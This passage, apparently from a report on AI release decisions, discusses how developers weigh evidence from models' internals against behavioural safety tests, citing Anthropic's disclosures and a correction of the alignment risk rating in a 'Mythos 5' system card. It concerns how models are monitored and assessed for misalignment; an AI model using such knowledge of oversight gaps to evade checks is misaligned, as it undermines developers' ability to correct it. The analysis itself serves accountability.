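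In each of these cases Anthropic investigated, disclosed what it found and made an overall judgement. No developer appears to have published a 2026 case in which evidence from a model's internals delayed a release that behavioural tests had cleared, or a rule set in advance for handling such a conflict. Most of the evidence on how developers handle these conflicts comes from one company that publishes a good deal about its models' internals, and a company that never examines its models' internals would have no such conflicts to report.

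The alignment risk rating in the Mythos 5 card depends heavily on overall judgement. The card's summary first rated the risk "low", and on 25 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" to match the body of the card. The correction was editorial and not based on new evidence. Without a published rule for weighing internal evidence against behaviour, outsiders cannot check which rating the evidence supports.
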